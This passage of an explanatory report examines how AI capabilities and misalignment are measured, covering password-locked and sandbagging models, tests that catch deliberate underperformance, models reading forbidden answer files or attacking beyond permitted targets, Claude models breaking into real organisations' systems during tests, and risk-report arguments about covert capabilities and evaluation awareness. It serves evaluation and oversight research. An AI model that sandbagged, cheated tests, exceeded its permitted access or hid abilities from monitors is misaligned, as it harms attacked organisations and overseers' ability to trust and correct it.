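| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Testers with only the standard set-up would have badly underestimated the most that GPT-6 Astra can do. The standard figures are still useful for comparing models that use the same plain tools. Extra effort helped a lot in the standard set-up but made almost no difference with the adapter, so an evaluator who tested effort only with the adapter would have wrongly concluded that it hardly matters on this benchmark.

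A model's result also depends on its budget of tokens, the fragments of text it reads and writes. For its simulated attacks on company networks, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) plots how many steps a model completes against how many tokens it has used, up to 100 million per attempt. These curves are more informative than a single score because a curve still rising at the limit shows that the limit partly determined the result.

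### Recovering abilities that researchers have hidden

Measuring how often elicitation works requires knowing what the model can do. Greenblatt and colleagues arranged this by training "password-locked" models, which perform well when the prompt contains a password and otherwise imitate a much weaker model. Performance with the password shows the model's true ability. The researchers then tried to recover that performance without the password by fine-tuning the model, which means training it a little further.

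| What the testers had | How much they recovered |
|---|---|
| One good demonstration, for tasks with long answers | Often most of the hidden performance |
| A few hundred correct answers, for multiple-choice questions | Most of it |
| Demonstrations by a weaker model | More than the weaker model's own level, but less than the full ability |
| Poor demonstrations and a way to recognise good answers | Most of it, if the demonstrations weren't too poor |

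A single worked example can't teach a model to program, so the model must already have had that ability. Testers have more trouble distinguishing between recovering an ability and teaching it when they need hundreds of examples and have no password to check against.

When the task was to explain what is wrong with a piece of code, the models never fully recovered their performance, probably because they couldn't imitate the demonstrations well. A more serious problem arises if a model's hidden ability exceeds that of any human, since nobody could then write good demonstrations. Testers could instead reward the model for good answers, but this fails if the model never gives one.

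Taylor and colleagues used larger models and made them harder to catch. One model, Oak, held back only on hacking tasks. Its "password" was a two-space indent instead of the usual four in the description of its tools, which few testers would think to try. One correct demonstration of the task was again enough to recover the hidden performance of both models that held back, but this sample of two puts the 95% lower confidence bound on the recovery rate at just 22%.

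The two studies got different results on whether training on one task brings out an ability on another. Greenblatt and colleagues found that unlocking one ability often unlocked others, even those with different passwords. Taylor and colleagues found that training on other tasks didn't help, probably because the models weren't holding back on those tasks, so there was nothing to unlock. Testers who want to use this method should therefore train the model on the exact task they are worried about, which requires at least one correct answer to it.

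### Signs of deliberate underperformance

A developer who suspects that a model is underperforming on purpose may want to test for that as well as measure what the model can do. One test comes from forensic neuropsychology, where clinicians examine people who may be faking memory loss. Someone who knows nothing and guesses on 100 questions with four options each will get about 25 right, and will get 12 or fewer only about one time in 1,000. A person who scores that low probably knows the answers and is avoiding them.

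*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applied this idea to small language models that researchers had told to underperform. The models mostly favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers. In a follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), options E and F received 58% of the answers under that instruction. Such a lopsided pattern could itself be a warning sign of deliberate underperformance, though a model that is bad at the test might also favour certain positions.

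Neither sign would be likely to expose Cedar, the other model that held back in Taylor and colleagues' game. Cedar has 70 billion weights, and the organisers trained it to imitate a model with 8 billion, including how likely that model was to choose each word. Cedar therefore made the same kinds of mistakes as a real, weaker model. Before the auditors were allowed to retrain the models, they wrote that Cedar was the only one of the five they were confident about deploying.

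Tools that read a model's internal activity did somewhat better in that game, but harmless habits such as double negatives triggered false alarms. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) cites a finding that these tools' performance varies between models and that they perform poorly on kinds of deception they weren't built to detect.

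### Scores that are too high

A solved task shows an ability only if solving it required that ability. A model can repeat an answer from memory if the answer was in its training data. Suppose a model can solve half of all questions of some kind, and 20% of a benchmark's answers were in its training data. If it has memorized all of those answers, its score is 20% + 80% × 50% = 60% instead of 50%. Evaluators usually address this by using new or unpublished questions.

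Models can also cheat. Suppose a model passes 60 of 100 programming tasks, but reviewers find that in 12 of those 60 it read the answer from a file it wasn't supposed to open. It solved the other 48 honestly, and might have solved some of the 12 if the file hadn't been there. Its score without cheating would therefore have been between 48 and 60, and evaluators would have to rerun the 12 tasks without the file to determine it.

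Models vary greatly in how often they break the rules. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test in which a model faces a difficult or impossible task and could go beyond the target it has permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. An evaluator who counted such runs as ordinary successes could have overrated Sol on the intended task, though the runs might still be evidence of a different ability, such as escaping a test environment.

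Even a genuine score on new questions may overstate what a model can do on the job, because most tests are tidier than real work. In DSIT and NCSC's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), a UK government case study, officials used AI to look for vulnerabilities in the government's public code. They caution that a high benchmark score doesn't necessarily mean a model can find and fix real vulnerabilities.

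### Zero Energy and the lower bound

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports a clear example of a lower bound. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with stronger security than AISI's earlier ones. Its designers chose not to plant a way in, so a model had to find one. The times and costs below come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

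| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

Twelve successes in twelve runs support a success rate of at least 78% on this network, with 95% confidence. They provide little evidence about how the rate varies between networks, since every run was on the same one.

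The success rate applies to taking over an unwatched network from inside, which is a narrower result than "GPT-6.2 Astra can hack companies". According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the network had automated defences but no security team watching it, was smaller than most corporate networks and had no real users. A configuration mistake gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, as if an attacker already had a foothold, though the models still had no passwords. AISI plans to test attacks from outside separately in the next version. AISI also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the figures show what the models can do, not what the public can get them to do.

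AISI describes the result as "a floor, not a ceiling". That is right for attacks under the test's conditions, since better tools or a larger budget could only have helped. But the models could do worse against a company whose staff can respond.

GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are harder to interpret because, as AISI notes, it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. A time limit can change the result considerably. If AISI had stopped every GPT-6 Astra run after 24 hours, it would have recorded more than half of them as failures.

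The asymmetry also explains how OpenAI's assessment of Astra could become firmer. Under OpenAI's safety framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if, for example, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI wrote that it "cannot rule out" that level, which means only that its tests had not set an upper bound on the model's abilities. The model's later successes, such as those on Zero Energy, are evidence that it meets the criterion, and they would still be evidence no matter how many other tests it failed.

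### When testers run out of hard tasks

Testers can't find the upper bound of a model's capability with a saturated test, one the model passes almost completely. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on a set of very hard mathematics problems and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test.

A harder test may still leave room above the model. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes challenges on real software and hardware, with these success rates:

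| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra failed the Elite challenges, but this is weaker evidence of a limit between Hard and Elite than it seems. Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, and Sol's success rate rose slightly from Easy to Hard. Either chance played a large part in these results, or the labels don't match what is difficult for these models.

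Before Claude Mythos 5 was released, METR (2026) tested it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly establish an upper bound on its abilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. It sometimes failed, for instance by misreading subtle instructions, and it prioritised poorly on a separate open-ended research task. METR concluded that these tasks couldn't establish an upper bound, and that it would need to develop more hard tasks to do so by testing alone.

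METR nevertheless judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't take over frontier research and development projects lasting several weeks and complete them fully and reliably on its own. It based this on test results that fitted a model roughly on the existing trend, its knowledge of what earlier models could and couldn't do, and a small amount of information from Anthropic that supported the same conclusion. This is a reasonable approach when tests can't settle the question, but it would fail for a model that had jumped well ahead of the trend without the tests showing it or the developer noticing. METR says a more confident assessment would take more time, tests and information. The judgement also covers only full and reliable automation, and a model that falls short of that could still do much of the work.

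### Novices in a laboratory

Some evaluations measure what people can do with a model's help, so they have to elicit good performance from the people as well as the model. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that represent the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a harmless virus. Half of the participants had only the internet, and the other half also had mid-2025 language models without the usual safety filters.

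In the group with models, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the other group. This shows no sign of a benefit from the models, but it is only weak evidence against one. The researchers had expected completion rates of about 40% and 19%, respectively. Because so few people completed the tasks, the study had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

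Other results from the same trial hint at a modest benefit. For growing cells, the success rate was 69% with models and 55% without (P = 0.059). When the researchers pooled the tasks after the fact, they estimated that participants with models were 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with models also got further through most of the procedures.

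The trial may have underestimated what a determined person could achieve. Four in ten of the participants with models never uploaded a picture, and the only training was a four-hour course. Heavier use alone might not have helped, though, since people who used the models more did no better at growing cells. But the trial also made the work easier than it would be in reality, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory, didn't have to obtain the materials, and attempted the steps as separate tasks. Hong and colleagues say the results may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate, and models have improved a great deal since the trial.

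The effect is much larger in tests done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, while accuracy rose by a factor of about 3.4. This result is compatible with the laboratory trial, because answering a question about a procedure and carrying it out by hand are different abilities. Participants in both of the trial's groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

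### The time horizon and a model's success rate

A common way to summarise a model's abilities is its 50% time horizon, a measure developed by METR. It is the length of task, in the time a human expert would need, that the model completes half the time. Evaluators run the model on many tasks for which they have human times, fit a curve to its successes and failures, and read off where the curve crosses 50%. A simple version of the curve is

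P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time, h is the time horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For a model with a horizon of 8 hours and a β of 1, the curve gives:

| Time a human expert needs | One attempt | At least one success in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 80% | Over 99.9% |
| 8 hours | 50% | 99.9% |
| 32 hours | 20% | 89% |

The last column assumes independent attempts. A model can therefore often complete tasks much longer than its time horizon if the user can retry and recognise a correct answer, so the horizon is not an upper bound on the tasks it can do. A user who needs the first attempt to be right can rely on the model only for tasks much shorter than the horizon.

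AISI also reports an "80%-reliability" time horizon for cybersecurity. The 80% refers to how often the model succeeds at tasks, not how reliably the evaluation measures that rate. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed a simulated network attack called The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. If the model's true success rate was 30%, a test with one attempt would have had a 30% chance of showing that it could complete the attack, and a test with ten attempts had a 97% chance. Ten attempts are much less reliable for estimating the success rate, because 3 successes in 10 are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%.

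AISI reports that a newer version of the model succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. That may be a real improvement, but if both versions had a 45% chance of success, their results would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. The newer version's 3 successes in 10 attempts on another network, Cooling Tower, are easier to interpret because no model had completed that network before.

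Estimates of the trend can be uncertain too. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated that the cyber time horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimated doubling time for the 80% horizon was 4.7 months. The earlier estimate implies that the horizon grows 2.8-fold in a year, and the later one implies 5.9-fold growth. AISI also limited the models to 2.5 million tokens per task when measuring these horizons, a fortieth of what it allows in its network tests. With more tokens, the models may be able to handle longer tasks than the published horizons suggest.

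## Scope and reliability in risk reports and regulation

Boards, regulators and customers seldom run the tests they rely on. They can judge a test only from what the testers tell them, so disclosure requirements matter.

### What official texts ask for

The EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, using standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art. It gave the European Commission power to enforce this from August 2026. More detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, which developers can sign voluntarily to help show that they comply. It asks for evaluations with three properties:

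- Internal validity: the results are true of the test setting and don't come from flaws in the method.
- External validity: the results are a good guide to how the model behaves outside the test.
- Reproducibility: repeating the evaluation with the same inputs, code and conditions gives consistent results.

External validity is close to scope. Reproducibility means consistency, and a test that is always wrong can still be consistent. Internal validity is the closest of the three to reliability, but a developer could argue at length that a method has it without estimating how often the method finds a fault.

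NIST's AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated benchmark evaluations issued for comment in January 2026, is also voluntary. It advises evaluators to decide what a test is for before choosing a benchmark, to quantify statistical uncertainty, and to claim only what the results support. Because it is about benchmarks, it is less useful for alignment audits, where evaluators know least about detection rates. Neither text sets a minimum detection rate, so developers have to argue that their tests are good enough.

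### How Anthropic argues from a clean audit

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* contains one of the most explicit arguments of this kind. It covers Claude Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable internal model called Model 2, as they stood on 15 July. Anthropic avoids the stronger term "safety case". A speaker in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* explains that the term implies rigorous methods backed by decades of failure statistics, which AI safety doesn't have.

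The part on misalignment concerns a model that uses its access to an organisation's systems to tamper with them or with the organisation's decisions. Anthropic lists eight ways this could lead to catastrophe, including sabotaged safety research and a model that copies itself to outside computers. Anthropic calls misalignment "severe" if it could contribute to one of the eight, "unknown" if the company has no reason to think it likely exists, and "pervasive" if it occurs across such a broad range of inputs that training or testing should reveal it.

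Anthropic's argument about severe misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive runs roughly as follows:

1. Anthropic trained its earlier models in similar ways and found no such misalignment in them, so it is unlikely in the new ones.
2. When Anthropic deliberately trained models to be pervasively misaligned, their misbehaviour wasn't subtle. Ordinary training is somewhat unlikely to produce anything that extreme.
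3. The particular training that Mythos 5 and Model 2 received is also somewhat unlikely to have produced misalignment that stayed hidden.
4. The alignment assessment would probably have found such misalignment, and it didn't.
5. So unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely.

For the fourth step, Anthropic argues that the assessment gives misalignment many chances to show, that evaluation awareness only partly undermines it, and that training hasn't simply taught the models to do well on it.

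Much of the conclusion follows from the definition of "pervasive", which excludes misalignment that testers could plausibly miss. Anthropic calls that kind context-dependent. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the context could simply be the model's confidence that nobody is testing it. Such a model could be very dangerous without being pervasively misaligned. The narrow definition makes the claim about pervasive misalignment easier to support, but the hard cases still have to be addressed. Anthropic addresses them in a separate claim, that the expected harm from unknown context-dependent misalignment is low, but it is less confident in that claim. It supports the claim with weaker versions of the same four arguments and the observation that a model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe.

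The steps also all assume that the models lack strong covert capabilities, which are abilities to deliberately undermine oversight, for instance by reasoning without writing it down or by misbehaving only when they are unlikely to be caught. If the models had these abilities, the clean record of earlier models and the clean assessment could both be misleading for the same reason. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would then fail too. Its evidence that the models lack these abilities comes largely from tests in which models performed badly. A model that can hide its abilities might also perform badly, which is a common problem with inferring inability from a failed test.

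Anthropic lists four limitations:

- The models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.
- Relevant abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as models grow.
- Evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.
- Context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find, and more harmful, than it expects.

Each of these would lower the assessment's detection rate or narrow its scope, but Anthropic reflects them in the final rating rather than quantifying them. It says the claims imply a very low risk, but it rates the risk as "low" because it has become less certain. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the previous rating was "very low", and Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents as the reason for the change. Raising the rating is a sensible response to evidence that a method can miss things, but it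 doesn't show readers how much less the method can now be relied on.

### Whether Anthropic would notice

If prevention fails, Anthropic expects to catch a misaligned model before it does catastrophic harm. For most threats from internal use, the argument has four steps, each considered probable: the model would try more than once, some of its attempts would happen where Anthropic is monitoring, the monitoring would detect at least one of them, and staff would then stop the harm. If each step has a 90% chance given the ones before it, there is a 66% chance that all four happen.

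The cybersecurity incidents are evidence about detection. During tests built by an outside partner, Claude models had internet access they weren't supposed to have, and they broke into real organisations' systems. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic didn't notice this until events at OpenAI prompted it to review about 141,000 old test runs.

That review had its own gap. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the first search found three incidents but overlooked a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Anthropic found these transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. This was a failure of coverage, since the search couldn't have found the incident in transcripts it never examined, however well it recognised break-ins.

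Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. An automated filter flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious. Finding all four supports, with 95% confidence, a detection rate of at least 47%, but only for incidents like the known ones. Even so, a scan of that size makes it much less likely that dozens of similar break-ins remain undiscovered.

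### METR agrees for a different reason

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's view in October. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

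METR (2026) had expressed a similar doubt in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. Its main disagreement was over how sensitive the alignment assessment was, given that the model might recognise tests.

The October review agrees with Anthropic that the risk is "low", but METR's argument for that rating has a narrower scope. Anthropic's argument, if sound, would also cover a much more capable model that Anthropic had trained and audited in the same way. METR's argument covers only models that aren't capable enough to do the harm. For more capable models, the case for low risk depends on the audit and the safeguards, which METR considers inadequate for the purpose.

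An argument from limited capability also needs an upper bound on capability, which METR's tasks had failed to provide for Mythos 5 in June. A later METR paper, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The argument METR relies on most is therefore weakening, both because models are improving and because the tests are becoming less informative.

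Jurkovic and colleagues describe the October review as relatively lightweight and based only on the internal version of Anthropic's report, so it is an assessment of the written argument, not an independent audit of the models.

### How the cost of a mistake sets the evidence needed

A detection rate that is adequate for one decision may be useless for another. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 2% chance that a model has a severe fault. An audit that gives a false alarm on 10% of sound models comes back clean. Let R be how many times worse it would be to release a faulty model than to delay a sound one. Releasing the model is the better choice if

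odds of a fault after the clean audit < 1/R

If the audit's detection rate is d, those odds are (2/98) × (1 − d)/0.9. The table gives the detection rate needed for different values of R, and the number of planted faults the audit would have to find without a miss to support that rate with 95% confidence.

| R | Highest acceptable chance of a fault | Detection rate needed | Planted faults to find without a miss |
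|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.8% | None | None |
| 100 | 1.0% | 56% | 6 |
| 200 | 0.5% | 78% | 13 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 96% | 67 |

In the top row, the developer could release the model without any audit, because the 2% it started with is low enough. In the bottom row, it would need more planted faults than any realistic human audit has used so far, and they would have to be as hard to find as natural ones. Anthropic's test of its own auditing on five models, in which a researcher caught all three saboteurs, supports a detection rate of only about 37%, which isn't enough for any row that requires an audit.

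The starting probability matters as much as the costs. If it were 10% instead of 2%, and R were 200, the developer would need a detection rate of 96%. People who agree on an audit's detection rate may therefore disagree about whether the audit is good enough, because they start with different probabilities for the model.

### A threshold that Anthropic may have crossed

The same reasoning applies when a company promises to act once a measurement passes a certain level. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), Anthropic has such a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, set at double the pace of progress before AI began to help. In August, Anthropic judged that it had not reached this threshold but said it was less confident than before.

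METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November after much fuller access to Anthropic's data, agrees that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. These findings are compatible because the threshold is meant as an early warning, which should come while the risk is still low.

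Suppose a company's best estimate is that AI has sped up its research 1.7 times, with a 95% range from 1.2 to 2.4. It can truthfully report that it has probably not reached a doubling, but if the errors are proportional, there is still about an 18% chance that it has. If missing the doubling would be ten times as bad as acting too early, the company should act at any probability above 1 in 11, or about 9%. Waiting until the threshold has "probably" been crossed amounts to treating the two mistakes as equally bad, and it makes the warning come too late to be an early one.

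The pace has probably risen since July. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that Anthropic is developing its systems twice as fast as last year. If that figure measures the same thing as the threshold, Anthropic has now reached the threshold, because last year's pace was presumably at least as fast as the pace before AI helped.

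Anthropic's earlier evidence on this question was weaker. In May, METR reviewed the corresponding section of the February report, which relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model. METR thought the survey gave little evidence about risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and people are poorly calibrated about such things. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no", which can matter in a small survey. If nine of ten people say no and the tenth doesn't answer, counting the blank as a no gives an upper bound of 26% on the share of similar people who would say yes. If the tenth would have said yes, the bound is 39%.

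METR still agreed with the February conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. But it thought Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to establish the conclusion, and that it would probably have disagreed on that evidence alone. A reader told only that an outside reviewer "agreed" could easily miss this.

### Whether to wait when nobody knows the detection rate

One argument for releasing a model is that present models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe whatever the audit finds. A Redwood Research post similarly argues that current alignment assessments aren't critical for models at the level of Mythos. This is the top row of the table, and METR's October view is similar. Another argument is that delay can leave users without a useful model or lead them to switch to one from a less careful competitor. If developers had to wait for a trustworthy detection rate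 on natural faults, they might never release anything, since they can't count the faults that nobody has found.

People who would rather wait can reply that the low starting probability depends on capability tests that are running out of hard tasks and on experience with weaker models. Anthropic itself warns that abilities and tendencies may change suddenly with scale. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that researchers have no agreed way to measure whether more powerful AI systems would try to undermine people's control over them. A company under pressure to release can also find reasons to start from 2% instead of 10%.

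A developer can settle many cases by repeating the calculation with the detection rate set to zero. If releasing the model would still be acceptable, the developer needn't wait for better audits and shouldn't cite the clean audit as its reason. If releasing would be acceptable only with a detection rate of 80%, the decision depends on a rate nobody knows, and waiting seems right, at least where the harm would be irreversible. Where the developer can reverse the harm, a limited release may be a better way to learn than a longer audit.

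The decision also has to come before the company starts using the model itself, because keeping a model from the public doesn't postpone this threat. Anthropic doesn't plan to release Model 2, but its staff use it heavily, and Anthropic considers catastrophic harm more likely to come from use within the company than from outside use.

### Relying on evidence that outsiders can't see

Developers have good reasons to withhold some evidence. In its April report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it had removed text that could help people misuse AI, along with commercially sensitive details that would be of too little benefit to the public. An internal team that stress-tests such reports could read the full text.

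An outside reviewer can partly make up for missing material by reading everything and reporting how much the missing parts matter. METR could state that its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four companies, left out nothing important to its conclusions apart from the redactions it noted.

Readers lost much more in November. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. That ambiguity makes the loss worse, because readers have to trust the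 reviewer's judgement in interpreting the evidence as well as its honesty in reporting it.

Cotra, who works at METR, argues that readers shouldn't have to do that. If evaluators publish their evidence and methods, outside scientists can form their own views and tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one. Gyges, a more hostile critic, doubts in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR could act as a check at all, because its staff have social ties to AI companies and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Anthropic did have the right to veto or redact the October review, but it did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions. That is somewhat reassuring about this review, but it can't show how a reviewer would behave if the risk were high and much more were at stake.

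The October review also provides a rare check on whether redaction affects what readers would conclude. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is only one case, but it gives readers reason not to assume that redacted material resembles the rest.

Redacted evidence should therefore count for roughly as much as an expert witness's opinion. It should count for less when the reviewer depends on the company, and least when the reviewer can't say which conclusions rest on the redacted evidence.

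### What a test report needs to contain

AISI gives a good short example of how to report a clean result along with its limit and the reason for that limit. It found that neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research. It added that this isn't enough to conclude that models never would, because every model it tested could tell its scenarios from real use when asked.

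A full report should cover the items below. Where the testers don't know something, they should write "unknown", because readers tend to assume that a missing figure is a good one.

1. **The claim and the decision.** State what the test was meant to establish, who will act on it, and how costly each kind of mistake would be.
2. **The target system.** Give the model version, settings, tools, safeguards and instructions, and the date.
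3. **The method as the testers carried it out.** Include their skill, time, access, budget and elicitation, and any departure from the plan.
4. **The test cases.** Explain how the testers chose them, what counts as one trial, and which important conditions they left out.
5. **The counts.** Report successes, failures, exclusions and missing answers separately, with a range for each rate.
6. **The judge.** Say who or what decided that a result was a failure, and how often that judge is wrong in each direction.
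7. **Detection and false-alarm rates.** Give the number and kinds of faulty and sound systems behind them, and explain why natural faults should be as easy to find.
8. **The linking assumptions.** State what has to be true for the result to hold in deployment, including how often the model recognised the test and what difference that made.
9. **The other evidence.** Say whether the conclusion would survive if this test counted for nothing, and which other arguments would fail for the same reason as the test.
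10. **Expiry.** List the changes to the model, its use or public knowledge that would require a new test.
11. **Withheld material.** Describe what is missing and why, who has seen it, whether the conclusion depends on it, and who could have blocked or edited the report.
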